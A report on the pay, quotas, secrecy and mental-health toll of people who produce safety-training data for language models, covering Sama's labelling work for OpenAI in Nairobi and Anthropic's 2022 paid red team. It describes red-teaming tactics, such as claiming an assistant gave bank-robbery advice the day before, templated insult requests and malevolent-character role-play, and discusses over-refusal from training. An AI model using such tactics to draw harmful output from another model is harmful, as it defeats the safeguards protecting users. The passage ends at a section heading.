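# Labour conditions of the people who write safety-training examples for language models

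## What safety-training examples are and who produces them

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, much of it from the web, but this stage of training does not specifically teach it to refuse requests. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore train their models further, partly on safety-training examples. These are requests, answers and judgements that teach a model how to handle harmful or sensitive requests.

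Many of these examples come from paid workers. Some write requests meant to draw harmful text out of a model, some write the answers a model should give, and others compare answers and decide which is worse. Few are employed directly by the developer. They work for outsourcing firms or through online platforms in Kenya, the Philippines, Ireland, the United States and many other countries. Some have complained of low pay, short time limits, insecure contracts and distressing material, though companies dispute part of this. These conditions may also affect the quality of the model, since it learns from whatever the workers write and choose, including work done in a hurry.

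### One request, followed through the work

A red-team prompt is a request written to get a model to say something harmful. For example, a worker on a project about privacy might ask how to read a flatmate's messages without her noticing. This invented example is milder than much of the real work. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which had some of its own people play the enemy in war games. Red teams now look for harms including hate speech, self-harm, terrorism and child abuse, much the same list that social media moderators work from.

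The worker then writes a benign counterpart, a harmless request with nearly the same wording but the opposite purpose, such as "How can I find out whether my flatmate is reading my messages?" A model trained only on the harmful version may learn to treat any mention of flatmates and messages as dangerous, and so refuse to help someone who fears being spied on. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

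The worker also writes an example of a safe response to each request. For the harmful request, the worker might decline to explain how to get into the phone and offer help with the quarrel behind the question. For the benign one, the worker gives advice on checking linked devices and changing the passcode. Many requests fall in between. A parent's question about how to see a child's messages may call for a full answer, a partial one or a refusal, depending on the child's age and the developer's guidelines.

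A rater, a worker who scores or compares a model's answers, then sees two answers the model wrote to the harmful request. One explains how to get past the lock screen and ends with a warning about privacy law, and the other declines. The rater picks the refusal, and that choice is a preference comparison. When raters compare answers to the benign counterpart, a needless refusal can win if the project asks which answer is less harmful, but it should lose if the project asks which is better.

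Finally, a second worker checks whether the red-team prompt asks for something harmful and whether the safe response follows the guidelines. The worker then approves the example, corrects it or sends it back.

### Where each product enters training

The request and the safe response are used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers by adjusting its internal numbers so that the worker's answer becomes more probable. The model picks up the worker's tone and mistakes along with the content. A red-team prompt on its own can't be used at this stage, because there is no answer to imitate.

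Preference comparisons train a separate reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a score. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The developer then has the language model answer many requests and the reward model score the answers, and adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method is attractive because one rater's click about a flatmate can influence answers to requests that no worker ever read, but a mistaken click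 can have the same reach.

A content filter is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones, leaving the language model unchanged. To build one, a developer needs labelled texts rather than safe responses or comparisons, so people have to read and sort a great deal of harmful text.

Workers no longer supply all of this material. In the *Google Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Google describes how it made safety data for Gemini 2.5. People, along with existing models and tools, produced adversarial prompts for supervised fine-tuning, and Google corrected bad answers with a mix of automatic recipes and human editing. For the reward model and reinforcement learning, it used synthetic prompts generated by models interacting with other models. Google gives no proportions, so it is unclear how much human writing remains.

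### Errors, disagreement and the kappa statistic

A tired rater who skims may notice the warning about privacy law and choose the answer that explains how to break into the phone. Such errors, in judgements or in written examples, are label noise, and a reward model cannot by itself distinguish them from considered choices. Careful raters can also differ, because reasonable people disagree about questions such as whether a parent should read a fifteen-year-old's messages.

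Researchers therefore measure inter-rater agreement, which is how far different raters give the same answer the same score, beyond what chance would produce. The last condition matters a great deal when one category is rare. Say two raters each sort 100 requests into harmful and harmless. Each calls ten of them harmful, and they coincide on five. They then agree on five harmful requests and 85 harmless ones, or 90% in all, which sounds excellent. Yet two people who each picked ten requests at random would on average agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

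kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. This modest figure is fair because the two raters agreed on only five of the 15 requests that at least one of them found harmful.

Nearly the same raw agreement can reflect much higher agreement after correcting for chance. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Two people scored each item independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 items. The average score was roughly 31 points before the companies responded, so if each scorer said yes 31% of the time, chance would yield 57% agreement and kappa would be around 0.75.

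A high kappa shows only that raters are consistent with each other. If every rater follows a mistaken guideline to reward refusals, both agreement and over-refusal will increase.

### From the developer to the worker

Several other groups do this work alongside paid data workers. Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research list salaried staff, outside experts (OpenAI recruited more than 50 to test GPT-4), and volunteers, over 2,000 of whom attacked models at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023. They also describe growing efforts to shift red-teaming to outside vendors, often overseas. Their essay gives no figures for how the work is divided among these groups.

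Usually, a developer decides what data it wants and sets the rules, and a data vendor recruits people, trains them and checks their output. A data vendor is a company that supplies an AI developer with workers or with the data they make. The worker sees a web page with a task on it. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", which covers most of the tasks in the flatmate example.

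Anthropic's risk reporting provides a rare figure for the size of such a workforce. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people on the company's human feedback platforms generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 2,700 each. These totals cover all kinds of feedback work, and the share that is safety work is unknown.

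The best overview of the vendors comes from SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational corporations. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (SOMO, 2026), Silva uses media reports, union statements and company publications to link at least 30 intermediaries to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the labour takes place in poorer countries. Silva says the list is probably incomplete. It also covers data work in general, including work for self-driving cars, and leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, so it shows how the industry buys labour but not how many people write safety examples.

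Silva divides the intermediaries into two kinds. Outsourcing firms such as Sama and TELUS Digital typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service to a client. Crowdwork platforms such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI offer tasks to a large pool of remote people, usually as independent contractors paid by the piece or by the hour. These contractors can generally choose when to work, but they risk having no tasks in a given week, and on some platforms a client can reject their work and pay nothing. The two kinds overlap, since Appen, which Silva counts as an outsourcing firm, also relies on "independent contributors".

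Fairwork, a research project that rates digital labour platforms, has assessed four of the 30 intermediaries, and all scored below 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen told SOMO that it has since introduced rates at or above the local minimum wage equivalent and offers wellness services to people on sensitive projects. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation overly subjective and said it has guardrails to keep earnings at or above local minimum rates.

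Clients have a good deal of power over vendors. Silva found vendors that got between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client. Google's contract with Appen provided about 30% of Appen's revenue. When Google ended the contract in 2024, Appen cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees. The number of contractors who lost work is unknown. US workers on the project had won a raise a year earlier. Google said it wanted efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers, and the timing alone does not show whether the raise played a part.

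### Timers, unpaid hours and secrecy

A task timer limits how long a worker can spend on one task, or how much of that time is paid. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reporters interviewed more than 50 contractors for the platform Outlier and its competitors about how these timers work. When the time runs out, a worker may have to either drop the task without pay or continue at a reduced rate. On some projects, a worker who also overruns the extra time is paid nothing.

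Task overruns and unpaid training both lower hourly earnings. Suppose a task pays $5 and allows 20 minutes, which is $15 an hour. If it takes 30 minutes, the rate is $10. If the worker also spends four unpaid hours reading instructions and passing tests for every 20 hours of tasks, the rate falls to about $8.30. These workers say unpaid training is common on platforms. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch that vendors present training as a qualification, and so a kind of bonus, although most of it is useless outside the project.

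People who agree to talk to a reporter are not a random sample, so the interviews are better evidence that these practices exist than of how widespread they are. AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South who averaged 22.7 hours a week on a platform, 7.8 of them unpaid. Some contractors value the freedom to set their own hours and accept the other conditions in exchange for it.

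Most of this work takes place under non-disclosure agreements, which forbid workers to discuss it. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes projects that have nicknames but don't name the client, and training materials that workers may not share. Dias could investigate Appen's work for Meta in Brazil only by contacting workers directly and joining the groups where they help one another. This secrecy protects a client's plans, but it also prevents workers from knowing whose model a disturbing task is for and from comparing terms openly. Silva notes that Amazon screens the vendors in its cloud marketplace for security and for whether their employees sign such agreements, but she found no indication that the screening covers labour conditions.

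### What developers disclose

Three of the 100 questions in the transparency index directly concern this labour. They cover the sources of new human-made data, the instructions the developer gives, and the workers' conditions. A developer can earn the point on workers by stating their pay, naming any country with at least a quarter of them, and describing their protections. It can also earn the point by admitting that it does not know.

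OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" to all three questions about its o3 model, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. Anthropic said that it uses internal teams and a variety of outside vendors, and called further details proprietary. Its contracts hold crowd-work vendors to wellbeing standards, which the scorers acknowledged as significant information on protections, but it gave no pay figures and got no point. Google withheld its sources, arguing that details about training data help attackers. That argument has some force for a dataset's contents and perhaps for vendors' names, but it is hard to see how it applies to an hourly wage. Google also cited guidelines that call for pay above the local living wage, but did not say what the people who worked on Gemini earned.

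IBM received every point in the part of the index that covers data, labour and computing, so fuller disclosure is evidently possible. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own choices explain much of the variation. However, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

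The law has so far done little to fill the gap. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data under 12 headings. The headings, listed in Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, include the sources or owners of the datasets, copyright, personal information and the use of synthetic data. None covers the pay, location or working conditions of the people who made the data.

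## Sama in Nairobi: labelling abusive text for OpenAI's content filter

Between November 2021 and March 2022, about three dozen people in Nairobi read and labelled descriptions of abuse for OpenAI. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco data vendor that markets itself as an "ethical AI" company. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in TIME magazine, brought their work to wide notice. It drew on payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents, and interviews with four of the workers, all anonymous.

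The Sama workers labelled harmful text but wrote no red-team prompts or safe responses. Their labels trained a content filter, not the language model, though OpenAI said the work also helped it remove toxic text from training data. The case is therefore better evidence about pay and exposure to distressing material than about how a model learns to refuse.

### The contracts and the daily quota

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and Sama set up separate teams to label sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, ranging from around 100 words to well over 1,000, and many were apparently taken from the web. Some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

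Three workers told Perrigo that they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the figure was 70. The difference matters for the quality of the labels. A worker who takes no breaks has just over two minutes per passage at 250 passages a shift, and nearly eight minutes at 70. Most adults take about four minutes to read 1,000 words, so a worker on the higher quota would have to skim the long passages or make up the time on short ones. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

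### Pay and counselling

Most of the workers were "agents", the most junior grade. They earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 for handling explicit content and a commission for accuracy and speed. Perrigo calculated that agents took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and up to $1.44 if they exceeded every target. The quality analysts who checked their work could take home up to $2 an hour. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

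OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said this rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, and that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. By those figures, the lowest-paid workers took home less than an eighth of what OpenAI paid. Sama would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts. The gap between $12.50 and a labeller's wage wasn't all profit, but Sama published no breakdown showing how much was.

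All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Sama offered counselling sessions, but all four described them as unhelpful and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly turned down requests for individual sessions. Sama called this incorrect and said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health provision. It said its "previous understanding" had been that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers opt out without penalty, but this statement does not show whether OpenAI ever checked.

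OpenAI's researchers described similar protections in their paper on the content filter, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). They wrote that counsellors vetted all the labellers before they opted in, and that labellers could leave at any point. They did not name any vendors or report how often anyone used the right to leave.

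### How labels train a filter

OpenAI began with a GPT model already trained to predict text and replaced its final layer with eight small networks, one for each category of content, such as hate, self-harm or sexual content involving minors. Each network estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a passage belongs in its category. Training adjusts the model to bring these estimates closer to the human labels. The filter can then score passages that no person has read, and a developer can block those that score above a chosen threshold.

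OpenAI confirmed to TIME that Sama's workers had contributed to a detection tool that it later built into ChatGPT. The dates and subjects match those of the filter described in the paper, but it isn't certain that the two tools are the same.

Harmful text is rare in ordinary use, so labelling random passages wastes most of the effort. In an experiment by Markov and colleagues, only 3.4% of randomly chosen passages were harmful in any category. The researchers therefore used active learning, in which the current filter picks out passages that it scores as probably harmful or is least sure about. About 40% of the passages chosen this way were harmful, and the filter improved faster in every category. The method uses a labelling budget sensibly, but it also exposes labellers to roughly 12 times as much harmful material for the same number of passages, which the researchers do not discuss.

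### Unclear instructions and wrong labels

Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions force labellers to rely on their own judgement, and that the resulting inconsistent labels impair the model's training. They responded by writing detailed definitions with many examples and holding regular sessions on passages where the outside labellers and OpenAI's own auditors disagreed.

In March 2022 a Sama worker in Nairobi was unsure how to label an explicit story that began with a rape and later became ambiguous about consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. Perrigo found no answer in the document where she had asked, and OpenAI declined to comment. She may have received an answer some other way. If not, she had to guess, and another worker could easily have guessed differently.

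Checking labels is also harder than it looks. In the random sample, 0.03% of passages contained hateful threats, so a worker who marked everything as harmless would be right about that category 99.97% of the time. The auditors instead checked ten passages per category that workers had labelled harmful and ten that the filter scored above 50%. They then calculated an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

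Precision is the share of a worker's "harmful" labels that the auditor agrees with, and recall is the share of truly harmful passages that the worker catches. A worker who marks every passage as harmless has a recall of zero and fails.

Some labelling errors remained. To find them, the researchers split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They flagged passages where the model's score didn't match the human label, and auditors checked a random portion of these. If more than 30% of the labels checked were wrong, workers relabelled all the flagged passages.

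A filter can learn the wrong rule from correctly labelled examples. An early version treated the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. To correct such mistakes, the researchers added pairs of sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object such as a blanket. These pairs serve the same purpose as benign counterparts. However, the filter got worse when the researchers added a large amount of machine-written text without checking its labels.

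Markov and colleagues do not report how long labellers spent on each passage or how error rates differed between vendors, so nobody outside the companies can tell how Sama's quota, whatever it really was, affected the filter.

### How the contract ended

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, and a billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories only after the work began. Staff in East Africa objected, and Sama stopped the pilot and cancelled its other OpenAI projects. It also dismissed people who it said had not vetted the request properly. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. It said it had not opened the images in question, so it could not confirm what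 they showed.

Four employees said their managers instead attributed the end of the OpenAI work to a TIME investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. TIME published the investigation on 14 February, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both accounts could be true, since the two events fell in the same month.

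Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months early, and OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling Sama's managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families". The workers had no say in the cancellation, which ended their exposure to the abusive material but also cost them income. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would leave text labelling and content moderation, cutting about 200 jobs.

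### Lawsuits and organising in Kenya

In July 2023 former workers on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their conditions and regulate the outsourcing of harmful digital work. The main court cases, though, concern people who moderated Facebook posts at Sama. One of them, Daniel Motaung, accuses Sama and Meta, Facebook's parent company, of misdescribing the job and neglecting moderators' mental health. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024, according to The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026), and the case continues.

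A larger group of moderators sued in 2023. The Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) puts the group at about 200 people and their claim at $1.6 billion. The technology site Tech-ish counts 184 and reports that the court postponed its ruling again in February 2026. Sama has said in its defence that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings.

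The central question in these cases is whether Meta owes anything to people it never formally employed. A ruling against Meta could matter to OpenAI and other developers, because they buy labour in much the same way. In November 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Parliament may instead limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations, through a bill that 35 workers have challenged in court (Fairwork, 2025).

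Many of the plaintiffs now belong to groups such as the Data Labelers Association and the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators. Organising inside Sama is harder. The company adopted a policy on freedom of association after 2023, but workers told Fairwork that they feared losing their jobs if they used it.

### Equidem's interviews

Equidem, a human rights organisation, studied the same kind of work across several companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms* describes a study of 116 data workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines. Equidem's own summary of the report, *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), lists 113 interviews and adds Ghana. Only 17 of those interviewed worked for OpenAI's subcontractors, compared with 42 for Meta's and 24 for ByteDance's, according to Altiorem's *The hidden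 human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. The findings therefore probably describe social media moderation better than chatbot safety work.

Some workers reported workdays of up to 20 hours. Others said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a shift and that up to 70% of their pay came from bonuses that managers could withhold. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites 60 incidents of psychological harm that Equidem recorded among 76 workers, including depression, panic attacks and post-traumatic stress disorder. One person may account for several incidents, and there was no comparison group, so the figure is not a rate of illness.

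OpenAI told Equidem that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. Meta said it requires its contractors to provide on-site support around the clock. Remotasks, a platform for data work, cited an anonymous hotline and other improvements, and ByteDance did not reply.

### Sama's workers after OpenAI

Sama now mostly labels images and video. Fairwork has followed conditions there since 2023, when it first scored the company 0 out of 10, then raised the score to 5 after Sama promised 24 changes. In 2025 it lowered the score to 3 because it could not confirm seven of the changes. Sama's minimum salary in Kenya had risen to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, above the legal minimum but below independent estimates of what a worker with dependants needs. Staff had only fixed-term contracts and could wait unpaid between them, but Sama agreed to count compulsory meetings and wellness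 sessions as paid time. Fairwork interviewed 32 workers, many of them found through unions and campaign groups, and Sama did not let it visit the sites or survey all staff.

In April 2026 Meta ended a large contract with Sama, and Sama gave notice to 1,108 people in Nairobi, about a third of its Kenyan workforce. They had six days' notice, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). Less than two months earlier, Sama workers had told Swedish newspapers that they were labelling intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people*. The timing suggests, but does not prove, a link with the workers' disclosures. Neither company has said whether the cancelled contract was the one for the glasses.

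Sama said it had tried to change Meta's mind. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) reports that Sama promised the workers counselling and help with the transition. Sama's exit from moderation three years earlier had not made its workers' jobs secure, because so many of those jobs still depended on Meta. Covalen, a Meta contractor in Dublin, has also cut jobs.

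## Anthropic's paid red team of 2022 and what its data taught models

In November 2021, as Sama's teams in Nairobi started labelling text for OpenAI, Anthropic began paying people in the United States to write harmful requests. By June 2022, 324 workers had made 38,961 attempts to get its models to say something harmful. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published the instructions, the pay and the conversations. Their paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, remains the fullest public account of such a workforce. A companion paper by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how Anthropic trained models on the workers' choices. Both accounts come from the employer, and Ganguli and colleagues quote only three comments from workers, all short and favourable. Both also describe one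 company's practice in 2022, when its models were far weaker than today's.

### Five conversations per task

The worker first read a warning about sensitive content and agreed to the terms. The instructions asked workers to hold conversations that would make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", to be creative, to avoid obvious profanity and to keep to one topic at a time. They listed a few example topics but did not define harm. Before starting a conversation, which Ganguli and colleagues call an attack, the worker wrote a short description of the plan for it.

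The worker then sent a first message, and the model produced two answers. The worker chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. Anthropic asked for about four turns but set no strict limit, and most conversations had one to four. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Each task consisted of five conversations, typically on different topics, and the worker could then take another task.

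Anthropic showed two answers because a model's answers vary between attempts, so a second answer gave another chance to catch a harmful one. Each click also gave Anthropic a preference comparison for training. Using the same click to steer the attack and label the data later caused problems.

Anthropic randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of model, each in three sizes, and the workers did not know which one they were talking to. It sent its regular workers suggestions through the messaging service Slack. One suggestion was to pretend that the assistant had given helpful advice the day before on robbing a bank, and to ask for a few more tips.

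Reviewers later sorted a random sample of 1,000 attacks by subject. The most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing (such as lying and cheating), and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were rarer. Attacks involving non-violent wrongdoing succeeded more often than those on the other common subjects, perhaps because they are subtler than a request for a slur.

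The red team wrote no safe responses and no harmless versions of the harmful requests. Anthropic collected ordinary requests for help in a separate project but didn't match them to the harmful ones. The models would have to learn the difference between a harmful request and a similar harmless one largely from requests about unrelated things.

### What speed was worth

Anthropic hired 324 workers. It recruited 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform where clients post small tasks at a fixed price, and paid them between $7.50 and $9.50 per task. The other 17 came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and earned $20 an hour. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could complete at least two tasks an hour, and concluded that everyone earned at least California's minimum wage, then $15.

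An MTurk worker who completed two tasks an hour earned $15 to $19 and had six minutes for each conversation, while one who completed four earned $30 to $38 and had three minutes for each. A full four-turn conversation in three minutes meant writing a plan and four messages, reading eight answers, making four choices and rating the result. Someone who thought hard about each attack and spent an hour on a task's five conversations would have earned $7.50 to $9.50. This is still more than five times what most of Sama's labellers took home per hour, although the MTurk figure is before tax, and living costs differ greatly between the two countries.

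A piece rate can hurry workers even without a task timer. Workers were paid for each completed conversation and earned no more for a clever attack than for a lazy one. Ganguli and colleagues do not report how long people took, so it's unclear how many worked quickly.

Bai and colleagues provide a rough comparison of the two ways of paying. Anthropic had a group of about 30 regular workers, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork, who did both the harmful and the helpful conversations. The MTurk workers produced 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. Bai and colleagues say this was because MTurk workers chose to do more work and because their pay "incentivized quicker conversations", but they do not separate the two effects. They found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from people on hourly pay, but published no measurement of the difference.

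Anthropic raised the pay rate when workers reported that some models were slow to answer, and it often paid bonuses to MTurk workers who lost time to technical faults.

Money was probably not the main obstacle to hourly pay. Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of the workers at $60,000 or more, about $1.50 per attack, and say that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. If every task had taken half an hour, paying everyone $20 an hour would have cost about $78,000. It would have cost more if people had slowed down, but allowing slower work was one reason to pay by the hour. MTurk, however, is built around payment by the task.

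### Templates, prolific workers and disagreement

Some workers filled tasks quickly by writing a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", and changing the X and the Y. Twenty groups of people and 26 letters would give 520 attacks from one idea. Ganguli and colleagues attribute such attacks to MTurk's incentives, since a worker who finishes more tasks in an hour earns more. They say that many of the template attacks are redundant but do not count them. The repeated examples have some value, because a model should refuse the five-hundredth insult as well as the first, but they add very little beyond the first few.

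About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. At two tasks an hour, with five attacks per task, 600 attacks take about 60 hours. Some workers were also much better than others at drawing out harmful answers, but the main results held after Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for differences between workers.

Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as "harmful", so it relied on the judgement of a few dozen Americans. Of the 115 workers who completed a demographic survey, about four in five were white and about two thirds had a degree. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can tell whether the most prolific workers resembled the rest.

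To test whether people agreed on what counts as a successful attack, Anthropic had three reviewers rate each of the 1,000 sampled attacks on the same scale from 0 to 4. It measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which extends the chance-corrected score described earlier to more than two raters. Kappa was 0.32 among the original worker and the three reviewers, and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes (3 or 4) or no. Some of the rise is expected, because Fleiss's kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as disagreeing just as much as a 0 and a 4. Leaving out the original worker raised the yes-or-no figure to 0.55, so attackers judged their own success somewhat differently from people who only read the conversation.

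These figures concern the rating at the end of a conversation, whereas Anthropic trained on the workers' choices between two answers. Bai and colleagues checked their own choices against the workers' on about 320 of these comparisons, covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, and agreed with them on about 63%. Two people choosing at random would agree on half, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26. They call the agreement poor compared with similar projects, though they suspect that the sample was harder than the rest of the data.

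Anthropic's researchers screened workers by reading samples from the most prolific ones. They kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and banned a few whose work was very poor. They did not screen by agreement. When workers reviewed each other's conversations in a trial, those who often raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the choice between answers was harder. A strict rule could therefore have removed some of the best workers and kept those who used templates. Reading samples favours good writers, and Anthropic assumed that they would also choose well between answers, which isn't necessarily true.

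Lack of expertise was another weakness. Some workers asked for instructions on making bombs or methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that they knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. A worker who cannot tell whether a recipe would work may choose whichever answer sounds more confident. The researchers suggested bringing in specialist organisations and letting workers flag attacks that need expert evaluation. The red team also missed some kinds of attack. Nobody asked for malicious computer code, although the models had trained partly on code. Anthropic's own staff found that a model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, a method absent from the released data.

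### Welfare measures and the survey

Before designing the tasks, the researchers interviewed people who had looked after the safety of content moderators at large technology companies, and they adopted much of the advice. Workers got specific warnings about what they might see and could avoid any subject they found upsetting, whereas Sama's labellers had to read whatever passages OpenAI sent. Anthropic also suggested that workers take breaks, go for walks, practise mindfulness, limit their hours on the task and alternate it with less harmful work.

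The advisers also recommended paying workers for their time, because strict quotas add to the stress of working with harmful material. Anthropic followed this advice for the reviewers, who read and rated other people's attacks for at least $20 an hour. It also paid the 17 Upwork attackers by the hour. The MTurk workers who wrote most of the attacks were still paid per task, so they earned nothing during breaks. Someone doing two tasks an hour lost between $2.50 and about $3.20 by taking a ten-minute walk.

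Anthropic gave reviewers the most protection because it reasonably judged that reading a stranger's attack is riskier than writing one's own. It recruited them only from Upwork, where it had a closer relationship with the workers. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they could talk to one another and to the researchers every day in a Slack channel.

The reviewers could also fill in an optional survey, rating how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). Ganguli and colleagues report 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. The average rating was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 each for "nervous", "ashamed" and "afraid", and 0.16 for "hostile". "Attentive" had the highest average, at 1.73, and "inspired" averaged 0.92. One respondent described the tasks as "so fun".

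This is good evidence that most of the responses described little distress just after the work, but an average can hide bad experiences. The 0.31 for "upset" could come from 15 responses of "slightly" or from three or four very upset responses among 45 calm ones. Some people must have answered several times, and Ganguli and colleagues do not say how many of the 15 people answered. Those who disliked the work may have left or ignored the survey, and those who stayed were answering a client who could offer them more work. The researchers had hoped to follow people's feelings over time, but the responses were too sporadic.

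No one surveyed the MTurk attackers in this way. Ganguli and colleagues say that red team members enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions, citing surveys and informal feedback. The survey of reviewers is too narrow to support this claim, and later studies found distress among people who write harmful prompts. The project had informal internal reviews but no outside ethics board.

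### From clicks to a reward model

Anthropic directed 17,739 of the attacks at the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), because it needed many comparisons from a single model. At that stage it had no safety training beyond a set of example conversations that showed it how to behave. By clicking on its answers, the workers produced about 42,000 comparisons. Anthropic used these and a separate set about helpfulness to train a reward model that gave lower scores to more harmful answers.

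Anthropic used the reward model in two ways. In rejection sampling, the language model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks out the least harmful, which leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Workers then attacked both kinds of model, along with two that did not use the reward model.

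By the workers' ratings of their own success, models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size. Larger RLHF models were clearly harder to attack than smaller ones when Ganguli and colleagues used the lowest reward-model score that any answer in a conversation received, but the workers' ratings of RLHF models showed no clear trend with size.

The score is the less independent of the two measures because RLHF trained the models to raise it. The workers' ratings are noisy, as the low kappa shows, but they do not have this problem. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that training on the workers' choices made models less harmful on average, but much weaker that the largest RLHF models were the hardest to attack. All the models still gave some very harmful answers.

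Careless clicks also harm the reward model less than one might expect. In the comparison with Anthropic's researchers, the largest reward model agreed with them slightly more often than the workers did, although it was trained only on the workers' choices. Occasional mistakes by tired workers partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Errors that nearly everyone makes, or that result from the instructions, do not cancel out, and Anthropic's data contained one such error.

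### Why evasive answers won

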